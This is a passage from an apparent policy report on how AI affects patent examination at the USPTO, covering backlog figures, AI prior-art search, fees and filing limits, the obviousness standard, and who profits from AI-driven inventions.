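From September 2025 to August 2026, the backlog fell by an average of only about 2,900 a month. At that rate the office would reach its goal in early 2031. GAO based its similar estimate on staffing, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Even so, a straight line from January 2025 gives too much weight to the first eight months.

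Examiner attrition rose from 2.9 per cent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 per cent in fiscal 2025 and was still 7.6 per cent in the year to August 2026. *GAO report confirms systemic patent quality issues at USPTO* (2025), an article on the advocacy site Patent Progress, counts 8,944 examiners in fiscal 2024. At that staff size, 7.6 per cent attrition means about 680 departures a year, compared with about 260 at 2.9 per cent. *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (Robertson, 2026) reported that the office planned to hire about 900 examiners in fiscal 2026 and 1,100 the year after. Most of the first year's recruits would therefore replace examiners who left.

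Recruits also work more slowly. A GS-7 examiner gets almost twice as many hours per case as a GS-14 examiner. If all 680 examiners who left were senior and every recruit were junior, the office would need about 1,300 recruits to replace their work. Many of those who left were probably junior, which makes the true number smaller.

The office has also demanded more of the examiners who stay. JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025) reports that examiners must now meet 100 per cent of their production goals, up from 95 per cent, without a matching pay rise. An examiner who just met the old standard could spend twenty hours on a case allotted nineteen, but must now finish it in nineteen. The office has also cut training. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that these demands may be unsustainable and could keep attrition high, in which case part of the extra output would only offset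 the work lost when examiners leave.

In six focus groups for an earlier GAO study, nearly 50 examiners overwhelmingly said that quotas continued to drive their performance evaluations, according to IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025). Patent Progress notes that examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality.

Although the backlog has shrunk, the average wait for a final decision grew by 11 per cent between January 2025 and August 2026. One reason may be that the average covers only completed cases, so it rises when the office clears its oldest ones. Another may be that first decisions create more work, which has moved some of the queue from before the first decision to after it. Most applicants respond to a rejection, and after a final rejection they can pay for another round by filing a request for continued examination.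 Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests have risen sharply, partly because the office has been getting through new applications faster.

### How Europe and Japan ration examination

The European and Japanese offices spend more on each application than the American one, according to Frakes and Wasserman. When owners of American patents also applied at both offices, the EPO granted 60 per cent of the applications and the Japanese office granted 64 per cent, but only 44 per cent succeeded at both.

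Both offices also avoid examining some applications. The EPO searches first and sends the applicant a report with a preliminary opinion, so the applicant can drop a hopeless case before paying for examination. In Japan an applicant has three years from filing to request examination, and many never do. The Japanese office also contracts out part of its prior-art searching to registered private organisations. In the early 2020s it issued a first decision about ten months after the request. American applicants waited an average of 22.6 months for one in fiscal 2025, but that figure counts from filing.

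Deferral would suit a time when applications are cheap, because the office would not have to examine those whose owners lost interest. But it would leave competitors uncertain for longer. A rival bottle maker might wait three years before an examiner began to decide whether a pending claim on a strapped cap was valid.

### What a billion documents add to a search

Suppose a search query wrongly matches one document in every 100,000. A collection of 100 million documents then produces 1,000 false matches, and adding a billion machine-written texts produces 10,000 more. At two minutes each, the examiner would need 333 hours to read the additional matches, more than seventeen times the time allowed for the whole application.

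No examiner would do that. Search tools rank their results, and the examiner reads perhaps the first 50. The number of matches then matters much less than how many irrelevant documents rank above the useful one. Suppose the useful document is the shampoo patent with the slit disc, and one in every ten million irrelevant documents scores higher. The table shows where the patent would rank, and where it would rank under a better method.

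| Irrelevant documents that score higher | Position among 100 million documents | Position among 1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 11th | 111th |
| One in 100 million | 2nd | 12th |

The added documents push the patent out of the examiner's 50 results with the first method, but the examiner still finds it with the second. A tenfold improvement in ranking roughly offsets an elevenfold increase in documents.

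This calculation assumes that the new texts resemble the old ones and are spread evenly over all subjects. A publisher who targets one product can do more damage. The 846,631 variations on a rival's bottle cap, described earlier, would all closely resemble a later application for a similar cap. If only one in a thousand outranked the shampoo patent, that patent would fall below 800th place.

The search tool can limit this by grouping near-copies and showing one from each group, but this may hide the only variation with the right combination of features. The office could also leave the publisher's archive out of its ordinary search, but the texts would still be prior art, and a competitor could use them years later to attack the patent.

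More documents can also save examiners time. An examiner needs only one good document, or a few to combine, to reject a claim. If the added documents include a workable description of the claimed cap, finding any copy of it is enough. The burden falls mainly on applications that deserve a patent, because the examiner has to look through many close but inadequate texts before concluding that none justifies a rejection. In the United States, these applicants also face a presumption that a cited document works.

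### How AI search works

Keyword search misses documents that use other words. An examiner who searches for "strap" will not find a patent that calls the same part a "tether". AI search tools are designed to avoid this by comparing meanings, usually in three stages.

First, a neural network turns every document into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors, for example by using applications paired with the documents examiners cited against them. The examiner's query, which can be a whole application, becomes a vector in the same way. A common measure of similarity between a query q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

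similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Suppose, for simplicity, that a vector has three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns screw caps, straps and slit valves. In a real vector, the individual numbers have no such clear meanings. The bottle-cap claim might be (3, 2, 2), the sports-bottle patent (3, 2, 0), the shampoo patent (3, 0, 2) and a paper on heart valves (0, 0, 3). Both patents score 0.87 against the claim, while the heart-valve paper scores 0.49. The search puts the right two patents near the top, but the scores do not show that anyone had a reason to combine them. A machine-written text that only lists all three features could score 1, above both patents.

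Second, the software looks for the query's nearest neighbours, the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's vector. Comparing the query with every vector would be slow, so the software builds an index in advance. For instance, it can sort the vectors into clusters, then check only the clusters closest to the query. This can miss a few good documents. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since even a billion vectors of 768 two-byte numbers take up only about 1.5 terabytes.

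Third, a slower model reranks the best few hundred results. It processes the claim together with one document at a time, so it is more likely to detect whether a strap and a slit disc belong to the same cap or merely appear in the same catalogue. Reranking cannot recover a document that the second stage missed.

### Measuring whether a search is any good

The usual way to test a search tool is to rerun the search for old applications and treat the documents that examiners cited as the right answers. *Recall at 50* is the share of those documents that appear in the first 50 results. *Precision at 50* is the share of the first 50 results that are relevant.

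Cited documents are an imperfect standard for testing a search tool. Examiners cite what they found, and if they mostly used keywords, the test penalises a tool for finding an equally good patent with different wording. The test also counts every cited document equally, although one may have disclosed almost the whole invention and another only a routine screw thread. A fairer test would have examiners judge a sample of the tool's results without knowing which method produced them.

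The most informative experiment on bulk texts would be to measure recall, add several million machine-written documents to the collection, and measure it again. Developers could include random texts and close variations on the test inventions. With 200 test applications that each have one known document, a recall of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so a test of this size would reveal only fairly large losses.

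Recall does not measure examiners' time, however, and a tool that finds more documents might also take longer to use. Suppose search takes six of the nineteen hours and AI halves that. The examiner then needs sixteen hours per case and can decide 19 per cent more cases. But if the tool also finds 40 additional documents that take three minutes each to check, the examiner spends two of the three saved hours checking them, and the gain falls to about 6 per cent.

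### What the American office has deployed

According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Will Transform Patent Examination for the Better* (2025), examiners already had Similarity Search, a tool that finds documents resembling an application. The USPTO's April 2026 budget request, *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission*, describes plans to refine this kind of search so that it suggests further areas to look in and lets examiners sort results by concepts they choose. Examiners of design patents, which protect a product's appearance, are to get an image search covering more than 80 registers worldwide. Other planned tools would help to draft and review decisions, summarise applications, and check eligibility and disclosure.

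The office has also tried giving AI search results to applicants. Under the Automated Search Pilot Program, an applicant could petition and pay a fee to receive an AI-generated search report before an examiner began work. The programme was for original utility applications filed between 20 October 2025 and 20 April 2026, and the petition was due on the day of filing (Mondaq, 2025). The report listed ten documents that might cause problems for the application. An applicant who saw the sports-bottle and shampoo patents on the list could immediately narrow or abandon the claim and avoid a round of rejection and reply.

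The office said in its budget request that it would evaluate the results before deciding whether to expand the reports. A simple comparison with other applications would be misleading, because applicants chose whether to join, and those who pay for an early search may be better prepared in other ways. In its 2025 study, GAO found that seven of fourteen pilot programmes at the office had not evaluated outcomes to inform decisions about expanding them. It also found that supervisors' quality reviews probably overstated how well examiners performed.

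In October 2026 the office turned to AI agents. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reported that Barry Schindler, by then acting commissioner for patents, said giving agents to examiners could shorten the review process to one year. That would be much shorter than the average times from filing to final outcome that the office forecast in its budget, which were 28.1 months in fiscal 2026 and 19.6 months in 2031.

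Schindler explained that "you can pick up the phone and have conversations". This is reasonable, since a half-hour call can settle a misunderstanding that would otherwise take months of letters. But JD Supra reports that since October 2025 the office has credited examiners for only one interview, which discourages such calls. The AI agents will help with this only if the office lets examiners use some of the saved hours for calls.

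The falling backlog does not show that the AI tools work. The office raised quotas, cut training and expanded AI search during the same period, and any of these could have increased the number of first decisions. A randomized trial would be fairly easy to arrange. Supervisors already distribute applications more or less at random, so the office could give a tool to a random half of the examiners in each group, then compare the two halves' hours, cited documents, grant rates and later reversals. If grant rates rose among examiners with the tool while the documents they cited became less relevant, the office would know that the tool had made examination faster but lowered its quality.

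### Applications drafted with AI

Language models can write patent applications as well as prior art, and each application takes the USPTO far more work than a text in an archive. Applicants generally don't have to say whether AI drafted an application, so filing totals don't show how many were written this way. So far, filings have not surged as submissions to arXiv have. New applications rose by 2.0 per cent in fiscal 2025, to 475,202, and the office plans for the same growth every year until 2031. Filing fees and lawyers' bills probably explain much of the difference, since posting a paper is free.

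In fiscal 2027 the office expects to receive 630,000 applications, including requests for continued examination, and to complete 673,000 production units, its measure of examiners' output. The difference of 43,000 is its capacity for reducing the backlog. Filings 7 per cent above the forecast would use up all of it.

AI-drafted applications may also be harder to examine. A model can easily produce a 300-page specification with dozens of alternatives for every part, and the examiner may have to search for many of them. In *AI Use at the USPTO*, the law firm Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton doubts that applications written mainly with AI, full of buzzwords but short on content, will survive examination. Even if they fail, examiners will have spent time on them.

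AI can also add work after the first decision. Since models are fairly good at finding flaws in rejections, applicants may be able to contest every rejection cheaply. Some of their arguments will be right, and the extra work on those improves the result, but the office has no quick way to tell which.

### Higher fees

A large company pays $2,000 in filing, search and examination fees for an ordinary application. In fiscal 2025 the office spent $2.77 billion on examination and completed 588,928 production units, or about $4,700 per unit. A unit is roughly one full round of examination, so the fees cover about 43 per cent of the cost. Wasserman similarly told a Senate committee some years earlier that examination fees covered less than half.

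The office makes up the difference with fees on the patents it grants. A large company pays $1,290 when a patent issues and up to $14,470 more to keep it in force for the full term. These renewal fees brought in $2.06 billion in fiscal 2025, more than half of all patent fee income. The office therefore loses money on each application it rejects. If it received 100,000 additional AI-drafted applications and rejected them all, it would need about 1,500 more examiners at current output per examiner and would lose about $270 million.

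Frakes and Wasserman have proposed restructuring the fees so that income reliably covers costs and the office has less financial incentive to grant patents. Charging $4,700 at the start would largely achieve both aims. It would also deter careless filing more than it would have in the past, because the fee makes up more of the cost of applying as drafting gets cheaper. If a model cuts the drafting bill from $10,000 to $1,000, a $2,000 fee rises from a sixth of the total to two-thirds.

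The cost would fall on inventors with little money and uncertain ideas, who now pay little at first and more only if the patent proves valuable. Discounts can protect them, but the discounted fees don't cover the office's costs. The poorest applicants pay $400 per application and can normally use that rate for only five applications, which together bring in $2,000 and cost the office more than $23,000.

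Fees are also slow to change. In *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026), Kappos, a former director of the office, told Congress that changing fees takes about two years and that the office has used its fee-setting power seven times in fifteen years. That power was due to expire in mid-September 2026 unless Congress extended it. At the hearing on 2 September, several lawmakers who disliked the office's recent policies asked whether to attach conditions to the power, according to Law360's *USPTO Policies Spur Reps To Float Conditions On Fee Power*. Kappos wanted a long extension without conditions. He said that when the office could not adjust its fees in the 2009 downturn, it froze hiring, and by May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners in that fiscal year and replaced nine.

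### Limits on filing

The office could cap the number of applications from each applicant, as arXiv did with papers. A cap low enough to have an effect would affect large research companies most, and they could split their filings among subsidiaries. Limits on each application are more practical. In October 2025, the office began a pilot that offers faster examination in return for a simpler set of claims. Applicants who accept can claim their invention in fewer ways, and everyone else waits slightly longer.

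Frakes and Wasserman would instead limit repeat applications for the same invention. Requests for continued examination make up 22 to 24 per cent of filings, or roughly 136,000 in fiscal 2027, so a limit could free a lot of examiner time. But some applicants would appeal. The appeal board expects only about 4,080 appeals that year. If one in twenty of the blocked requests became an appeal, the board would receive 6,800 more, raising the total to more than two and a half times the forecast. An applicant who needed one more round to correct an examiner's mistake would also face a slower and more expensive remedy.

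### Making applicants search

Applicants for US patents must disclose relevant prior art they know about, but they don't have to look for any. A duty to search would shift work to the people who know the invention best. If each search cost $1,000, searches for the 494,000 new applications expected in fiscal 2027 would cost applicants about half a billion dollars. AI search could reduce that cost, although a lawyer would still have to read the results.

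Applicants also have an incentive to search badly, so an examiner would probably have to repeat much of the work. A cautious applicant might instead submit 500 documents that a model found in a few minutes. In 2007 the office adopted a version of this duty, with rules requiring applicants with many claims to search the prior art and explain why their claims were patentable. A court blocked the rules before they took effect, and the office withdrew them in 2009.

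Under a narrower duty, the office would run the search and list ten documents, as in the pilot, and the applicant would have to explain how the claims differ from each one before examination began. The designer of the bottle cap could point out in a paragraph that neither earlier patent describes a strap and disc moulded as one piece. Applicants would resist even this duty, because a careless sentence about an irrelevant machine-written page could later narrow a good patent.

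## What a higher bar does to the incentive to automate research

A firm that automates its research pays for models, data and laboratory equipment, and hopes the resulting inventions will earn the money back. If examiners start to assume that the skilled person has similar tools, some of those inventions will not get patents. Whether automation is still profitable depends largely on which of the firm's costs it has reduced.

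### How much research machines do in late 2026

The most detailed measurements come from AI companies studying their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development.

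*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes a different measure, the share of AI research that AI performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into categories, then had its model Claude investigate how people and AI carried out each kind of task and a separate Claude model grade the level of automation. By August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the measured work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but it did none of that work fully autonomously.

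Because Anthropic's own model did the grading, an outside check is useful. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic in October. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate.

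AI research is unusually easy to automate because an agent can often test an idea by running a program. Drugs have to be tested in patients, which is much slower. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with generative AI, took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to selecting rentosertib, a candidate treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In June 2025, more than four years after that selection, Xu and colleagues published the results of a twelve-week trial of 71 patients in *Nature Medicine*. By the end of the trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the drug still needed larger and longer trials.

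### Separating discovery from validation

An invention's cost has two parts. *Discovery* is the search for a promising idea, and *validation* is the work of proving that the idea succeeds in practice and getting it ready for sale. Let D be the cost of discovery and T the cost of validation, which is mostly testing. Let E be the profit with exclusivity and N the profit without it, both before subtracting D and T. A firm needs a patent to make the invention worthwhile when

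N < D + T ≤ E

The firm will go ahead without a patent if N covers the total cost, and a patent won't help if even E doesn't cover it. The table applies this to a drug and a piece of software, using hypothetical figures in millions of dollars. Each figure is an average per successful invention, so it includes the cost of failures.

| | Discovery | Validation | Total cost | Profit without exclusivity | Profit with exclusivity | Needs a patent? |
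|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, before AI | 50 | 400 | 450 | 200 | 900 | Yes |
| Drug, with AI | 1 | 400 | 401 | 200 | 900 | Yes |
| Software, before AI | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 20 | Yes |
| Software, with AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 20 | No |

AI cuts the cost of discovery by 98 per cent in both cases, which may make both ideas obvious. Refusing the software patent is sensible because the public will get the software anyway, but if the drug patent is refused, nobody will develop the drug. The obviousness test doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how hard the idea was, while the need for a patent depends on the total cost.

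The firm would stop needing a patent for the drug only if validation cost less than $199 million. Better predictions might lower the cost that far by reducing the number of failures. Suppose that each candidate costs $40 million to test and one in ten succeeds, which gives the $400 million in the table. If AI raises the success rate to one in five, validation costs $200 million and the total is $201 million, so the firm still needs a patent. At one in four, the total is $161 million and the firm no longer needs one.

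Making guesses easier to produce therefore has a different effect from making them more accurate. *Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) models research as a search through a vast number of possible designs. A predictive model ranks the designs, and researchers test them in order. Better rankings raise the chance of success and shorten the search, but researchers may not get these benefits unless they also invest in testing capacity.

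Accurate predictions make an invention easier to reject as obvious, so if a model predicted everything that mattered, the bar would rise just as validation became cheaper. But a drug model may predict very well whether a molecule attaches to its target and hardly at all whether it helps patients. An examiner could then reject the molecule as obvious even though turning it into a medicine would still mean risking $400 million.

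AI may also reduce N, because rivals with the same tools can copy a product sooner. If the software's profit without exclusivity fell from $3 million to $0.5 million, it would no longer cover the new cost of $0.6 million, and the firm would need a patent again. This is most likely where the first firm must pay for work its imitators can skip, such as finding out whether anyone wants the product.

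### What automation is worth to the firm

Subtracting the costs from the profits shows how a refusal changes the decision to automate.

| Net profit, $ million | Drug | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Old method, with a patent | 450 | 14.5 |
| Automated, with a patent | 499 | 19.4 |
| Old method, no patent | −250 | −2.5 |
| Automated, no patent | −201 | 2.4 |

With patents available, automation is worth $49 million per drug and $4.9 million per software invention, the amounts it saves on discovery. Without patents, it is worth nothing to the drug company, which won't develop the drug whether or not it automates discovery. The software firm still gains $2.4 million, because automation makes an unprofitable project profitable.

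Suppose the automated system costs $100 million to build. With patents, a company recovers that cost after three drugs or 21 software inventions. Without patents, a software firm needs 42 inventions, and a drug company never recovers the cost. A higher bar would therefore slow automation in software but could stop it for drugs that need a patent.

The drug company couldn't avoid the problem by returning to its old methods, because the bar depends on the field's ordinary tools, not the applicant's. It could try to stay ahead of the field with a better private model. That increases the reward for building such a model, but it also gives the company a reason not to share it, because the company's own later inventions become easier to reject if competitors adopt the model.

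### Asking whether the patent induced the invention

In *Graham*, the Supreme Court said the obviousness test is meant to identify inventions that would not be "disclosed or devised but for the inducement of a patent". *The Inducement Standard of Patentability* (Abramowicz and Duffy, 2011) argues that courts should use this as the test itself. An invention would deserve a patent if, without the prospect of one, it would not have appeared for a substantial time.

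How much sooner a patent brings about an invention matters because most inventions would appear eventually. If somebody would have written the same software three months later, the public gets it three months earlier in exchange for up to twenty years of exclusivity. The exchange is much better for the public when the patent covers a drug that would otherwise have waited thirty years for a sponsor.

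Under this standard, the drug in the example would get a patent even if every chemist's software ranked the molecule first. The automated software would not, even if the idea was ingenious. People who solve an old problem in an afternoon could also be denied a patent, since an invention that cost almost nothing and earns a profit without exclusivity may not need the inducement of a patent.

The main objection is that examiners don't know the costs or the profits. An applicant could attribute $2.6 million of its data-centre bill to discovering the software, which would raise the total cost to $3.1 million and make a patent appear necessary. A drug company usually files years before it knows what the trials will cost or how well the drug will sell. Courts have more time and can demand a company's accounts, but by the time they hear a case they also know whether the product succeeded.

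Applying the standard to whole classes of inventions would be easier than applying it to each application. A legislature can find out that new medicines need expensive trials and most software doesn't, then write different rules for each. That loses some accuracy, but it doesn't require an examiner with nineteen hours per application to forecast a drug's sales.

### Drugs that companies leave on the shelf

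Evidence from pharmaceuticals suggests that the mismatch between obviousness and cost already affects research. Roin (2009) argues in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* that drug companies check a compound's patent position before they pay for trials and routinely drop candidates whose protection looks weak. Some of these compounds appeared in an earlier publication, and others look obvious because they resemble known drugs, but neither fact reduces the cost of the trials.

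Copying, by contrast, is cheap. A generic manufacturer generally has to show that its version delivers the same active ingredient to the body in the same way, and it can rely on the original company's trials for safety and effectiveness. The company that paid for those trials would therefore face competitors that had avoided its largest expense.

The number of drugs the public loses this way is hard to estimate, because companies rarely publish lists of the compounds they have abandoned and nobody can know which would have passed their trials. Roin relied largely on accounts of how the industry makes decisions, which are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Abandoning an unpatentable compound also does not always deprive the public of a treatment, because the company may replace it with a patentable one that works equally well.

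*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found statistical evidence that exclusivity affects which drugs companies test. Companies usually file patents before trials begin, so a long trial uses up years of protection. Companies ran fewer trials for early-stage cancers, where patients live longer and so trials take longer to show that a drug extends life. The pattern was different for blood cancers, where regulators accept earlier signs of success. The study estimated that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias against long trials.

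Some of that bias may come from corporate impatience, which would exist without patents. The study also concerns shorter protection rather than no protection. But if losing a few years of exclusivity discourages trials, losing all of it should discourage them more.

Machine-generated lists and a better-equipped skilled person could both make more drugs unpatentable, but companies can get around the lists more easily. If a published list contains the exact molecule, a chemist with AI may quickly find an unlisted variant. But if the molecule is obvious because a skilled person would find it using ordinary models, the variant is probably obvious too.

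### When a higher bar leads to more research

In industries where each invention soon replaces the last, refusing some patents can increase the reward for research. A low bar makes it easier to get a patent, but it also makes it easier for someone else to patent the improvement that ends the first patent's profits. A higher bar prevents patents on minor improvements, so the remaining patents stay profitable for longer.

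*A Patentability Requirement for Sequential Innovation* (O'Donoghue, 1998) models firms that choose how large an improvement to attempt. If the patent office grants patents only for large improvements, firms aim for larger ones. These take longer to achieve, so each market leader keeps its position longer. These longer leads can encourage enough additional research to outweigh the loss of small inventions.

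Hunt (2004), in *Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation*, finds that research first rises and then falls as the bar goes up. The bar that produces the most innovation is higher in industries that innovate quickly. A simplified version shows why. If a share p of discoveries earns a patent, each patent brings an average yearly profit of v until the next patented discovery replaces it, the industry makes λ discoveries a year and the interest rate is r, the average reward for a discovery is

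pv / (r + λp)

Suppose half of all discoveries are major and earn $10 million a year, and the other half are minor and earn $4 million. A low bar allows patents on both, so p is 1 and v is $7 million. A high bar allows patents only on the major ones, so p is one half and v is $10 million. Unpatented minor discoveries are free for everyone to use and give nobody an advantage. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

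| Discoveries in the industry | Average reward with a low bar | Average reward with a high bar |
|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | $46.7 million | $40.0 million |
| One a year | $6.4 million | $8.3 million |

In the slow industry, the high bar reduces the reward by 14 per cent because inventors lose the income from minor discoveries and gain little from longer leadership. In the fast industry, it raises the reward by 31 per cent. If a discovery costs $7 million to make, research in the fast industry is profitable only under the high bar. AI that speeds up discovery could turn a slow industry into a fast one, which would be a reason to raise the bar.

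This argument fits software better than medicine. A cholesterol drug may keep earning money for years after a better one arrives, and having fewer small rival patents would not pay for its trials. The models also assume a bar that excludes *small* improvements, while a bar based on an AI-equipped skilled person would exclude *easy* ones. An AI might easily find a catalyst that halves a factory's energy use, and a higher obviousness standard would rule out a patent despite the size of the advance. A tiny improvement that no AI could predict might still be patentable.

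### Whether machine-made inventions are scarce

A more radical argument is that machine-made inventions don't need patents at all. As Nakayama explains it, patents exist to correct a market failure in which inventors produce too few inventions because others can copy them without paying. That reasoning depends on inventions being scarce. If AI can generate them without limit, there is no shortage to correct. Opponents of protection also fear that an enormous number of patents would obstruct business, and they point out that developers can already patent the AI technology itself.

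Supporters of protection reply that companies need a return on large investments in AI research and that countries are competing for those investments. They also argue that patents encourage disclosure. If an invention is difficult even with standard AI, the public benefits from learning how it works, and its owner might otherwise keep it secret.

Nakayama reports an answer to the disclosure argument. An invention beyond the reach of standard AI must come either from a person who used AI skilfully, who can already get a patent, or from an exceptional AI system, whose developer can patent the system. This answer is incomplete because patenting the system requires disclosing the system but not every catalyst it finds, so the owner could still use a catalyst secretly in a factory.

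Japanese law does not allow patents on inventions without a human inventor, and Maeda sees no evidence so far that companies need them. Maeda accepts Nakayama's argument in cases where someone uses the output of an existing general-purpose model almost unchanged. The case might be different if a company had built an AI system specifically to produce one invention. If a need for protection did emerge, the legislature could create a right, but it would first have to decide who should own it.

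The scarcity argument applies better to discovery than to validation. Suggestions for new drugs are already plentiful, but few have passed trials, and copying can still discourage companies from paying for trials. The argument is convincing for software that a model can write and test in an afternoon, but it doesn't show that a company would spend $400 million testing a molecule that its competitors could sell the next day.

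Maeda's exception has a similar limit. A company that spends $50 million on a specialised model has a large discovery cost to recover, but the cost per invention depends on how many inventions the model produces. If the model finds 500 useful materials, that cost is only $100,000 per material.

### Other ways to pay for an invention

A shorter patent term would reduce the harm from patents on easy inventions. Suppose a software invention costs $5 million in total and earns $3 million without exclusivity or $20 million with it. If the extra $17 million accrues evenly over twenty years, the firm needs a little over two years of protection to break even. The Tokyo District Court hinted at a separate term for autonomous AI inventions in 2024, when it rejected an application that named the AI system DABUS as the inventor. Nakayama suggests that twenty years may be too long if inventions are no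 longer scarce.

A shorter term could be disastrous for drugs because patent terms run from filing. If trials take ten years, a ten-year patent expires on the day sales begin. A general reduction would also conflict with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires patents to last at least twenty years from filing. A country could create a separate right for machine-made inventions, but applicants could avoid it by naming a person as the inventor. Nakayama doubts that a duty to disclose the use of AI would stop this in Japan, which has no equivalent of American discovery, the procedure that makes parties to a lawsuit hand over documents.

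Regulatory exclusivity fits the drug problem much better. Roin proposed using it to reward companies for completing trials, regardless of whether the compound was new or obvious. The United States already gives new small-molecule drugs five years of protection, starting at approval, and gives biological drugs twelve. In the earlier example, exclusivity adds $700 million to the drug's profit. If that accrues evenly over twelve years of sales, each year is worth about $58 million, and the company needs about three and a half years of exclusivity to recover its $401 million. Five years would cover a total cost of up to about $490 million.

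This approach lets the patent office raise the obviousness bar without making the trials unprofitable. It also avoids any argument about who or what invented the molecule. But the length of protection has to suit a wide range of drugs, and patients pay higher prices for all of them. The approach also doesn't help with products that don't need a regulator's approval.

Prizes and public funding can pay for validation without exclusivity. In 2020 the publicly funded RECOVERY trial tested dexamethasone, an old and cheap steroid, on patients in hospital with COVID-19. The drug reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. No company had much reason to run that trial, since any generic manufacturer could have supplied the drug. For new products, a government can promise in advance to pay. Several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to encourage the supply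 of pneumococcal vaccines to poorer countries, and tied payment to doses delivered.

A prize has to reward a tested product. If it rewards untested candidates, a firm can submit 10,000 model outputs and leave the expensive testing to somebody else. The sponsor must also know what it wants and roughly what it should pay. That is possible for a vaccine against a known disease, but much harder for a type of software that nobody has thought of yet.

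These remedies leave a gap for expensive products outside medicine. A battery material might cost $1 million to discover with AI and $100 million to prove in a pilot factory, then earn $60 million without exclusivity or $250 million with it. No regulator approves battery materials, governments fund only some pilot factories, and a competitor may be able to work out the composition by analysing a battery.

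Patent offices could fill the gap by weighing development costs in the obviousness test. If ordinary models suggested the material but proving it would cost far more than anyone could recover without a patent, an examiner could count that against a finding of obviousness. American law currently leans against this approach. In *In re Farrenkopf* (1983), the Federal Circuit held that a combination can be obvious even if its expense would deter a business from making it. A new rule would also need evidence of costs, which applicants could exaggerate just as they could under the inducement standard.

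A more serious problem is that the patent might go to the wrong firm. Companies file before they build the pilot factory, so the first applicant may have done nothing except run the model. If the office granted a patent on an easy idea because it was expensive to validate, that applicant could demand royalties from whoever later spent the $100 million. The office could make the patent lapse unless its owner started serious testing within, say, five years, but it would then have to distinguish real development from a token experiment.

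## Who captures the returns from AI-driven invention

Suppose an AI system finds a catalyst that makes methanol more cheaply. The firm that ran the system might profit, but so might the company that sold it access to the model, the owners of methanol plants, and the paint makers who buy the methanol. A patent affects the split because its owner can charge everyone who uses the invention. When patents are harder to get, more of the gain goes to whoever controls something else the invention depends on.

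| Possible winner | Source of income | Effect of weaker patents | Effect of stronger patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that runs the AI | Sales or licences | It needs a factory, a head start or a secret | It can license the invention without making anything |
| Model developer | Usage fees and subscriptions | Loses customers whose research depends on patents | Gains such customers |
| Owners of computing power | Rent for processors | Demand follows the amount of research | The same |
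| Owners of data | Licences, or better predictions of their own | Private data matters more, as a lead that rivals can't copy | Data helps to win patents, but the patent owner takes more of the gain |
| Owners of factories, trials and distribution | Margins on the finished product | They use inventions without paying for them | They share the gain with the patent owner |
| Users | Lower prices and better products | Prices fall sooner, if anyone still develops the product | Prices stay high until the patent expires, but more products may exist |

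Model developers normally get no share of a customer's invention. OpenAI's agreement with business customers sets fees, including fees based on usage, so a customer who finds a blockbuster drug pays no more than one who uses the same number of tokens to find a useless drug. A developer whose model was far ahead could raise its prices or keep the model for its own research. If several models are about equally good, competition holds prices down and the customer keeps more of the returns.

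Users may already get most of the gain from innovation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2 per cent of the value of technological advances since 1948. The estimate covers whole industries and depends on strong assumptions about competition, so it is weak evidence about any single drug or catalyst.

### When copying is easy

The economist David Teece asked in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why inventors so often lose out to imitators. One of his examples was EMI, a British music and electronics company that launched the first CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI left the scanner business within a decade, while General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment, did well.

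In Teece's explanation, who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can imitate it and who owns the *complementary assets*, such as factories, sales networks and repair services, that turn it into a product. If imitation is easy, competition lowers the price of the invention itself. Customers still need the complementary assets, and their owners can charge a lot if few others have them. A network of engineers who know how to maintain scanners in 500 hospitals is therefore a bigger advantage than an ordinary machine shop, which anyone can hire.

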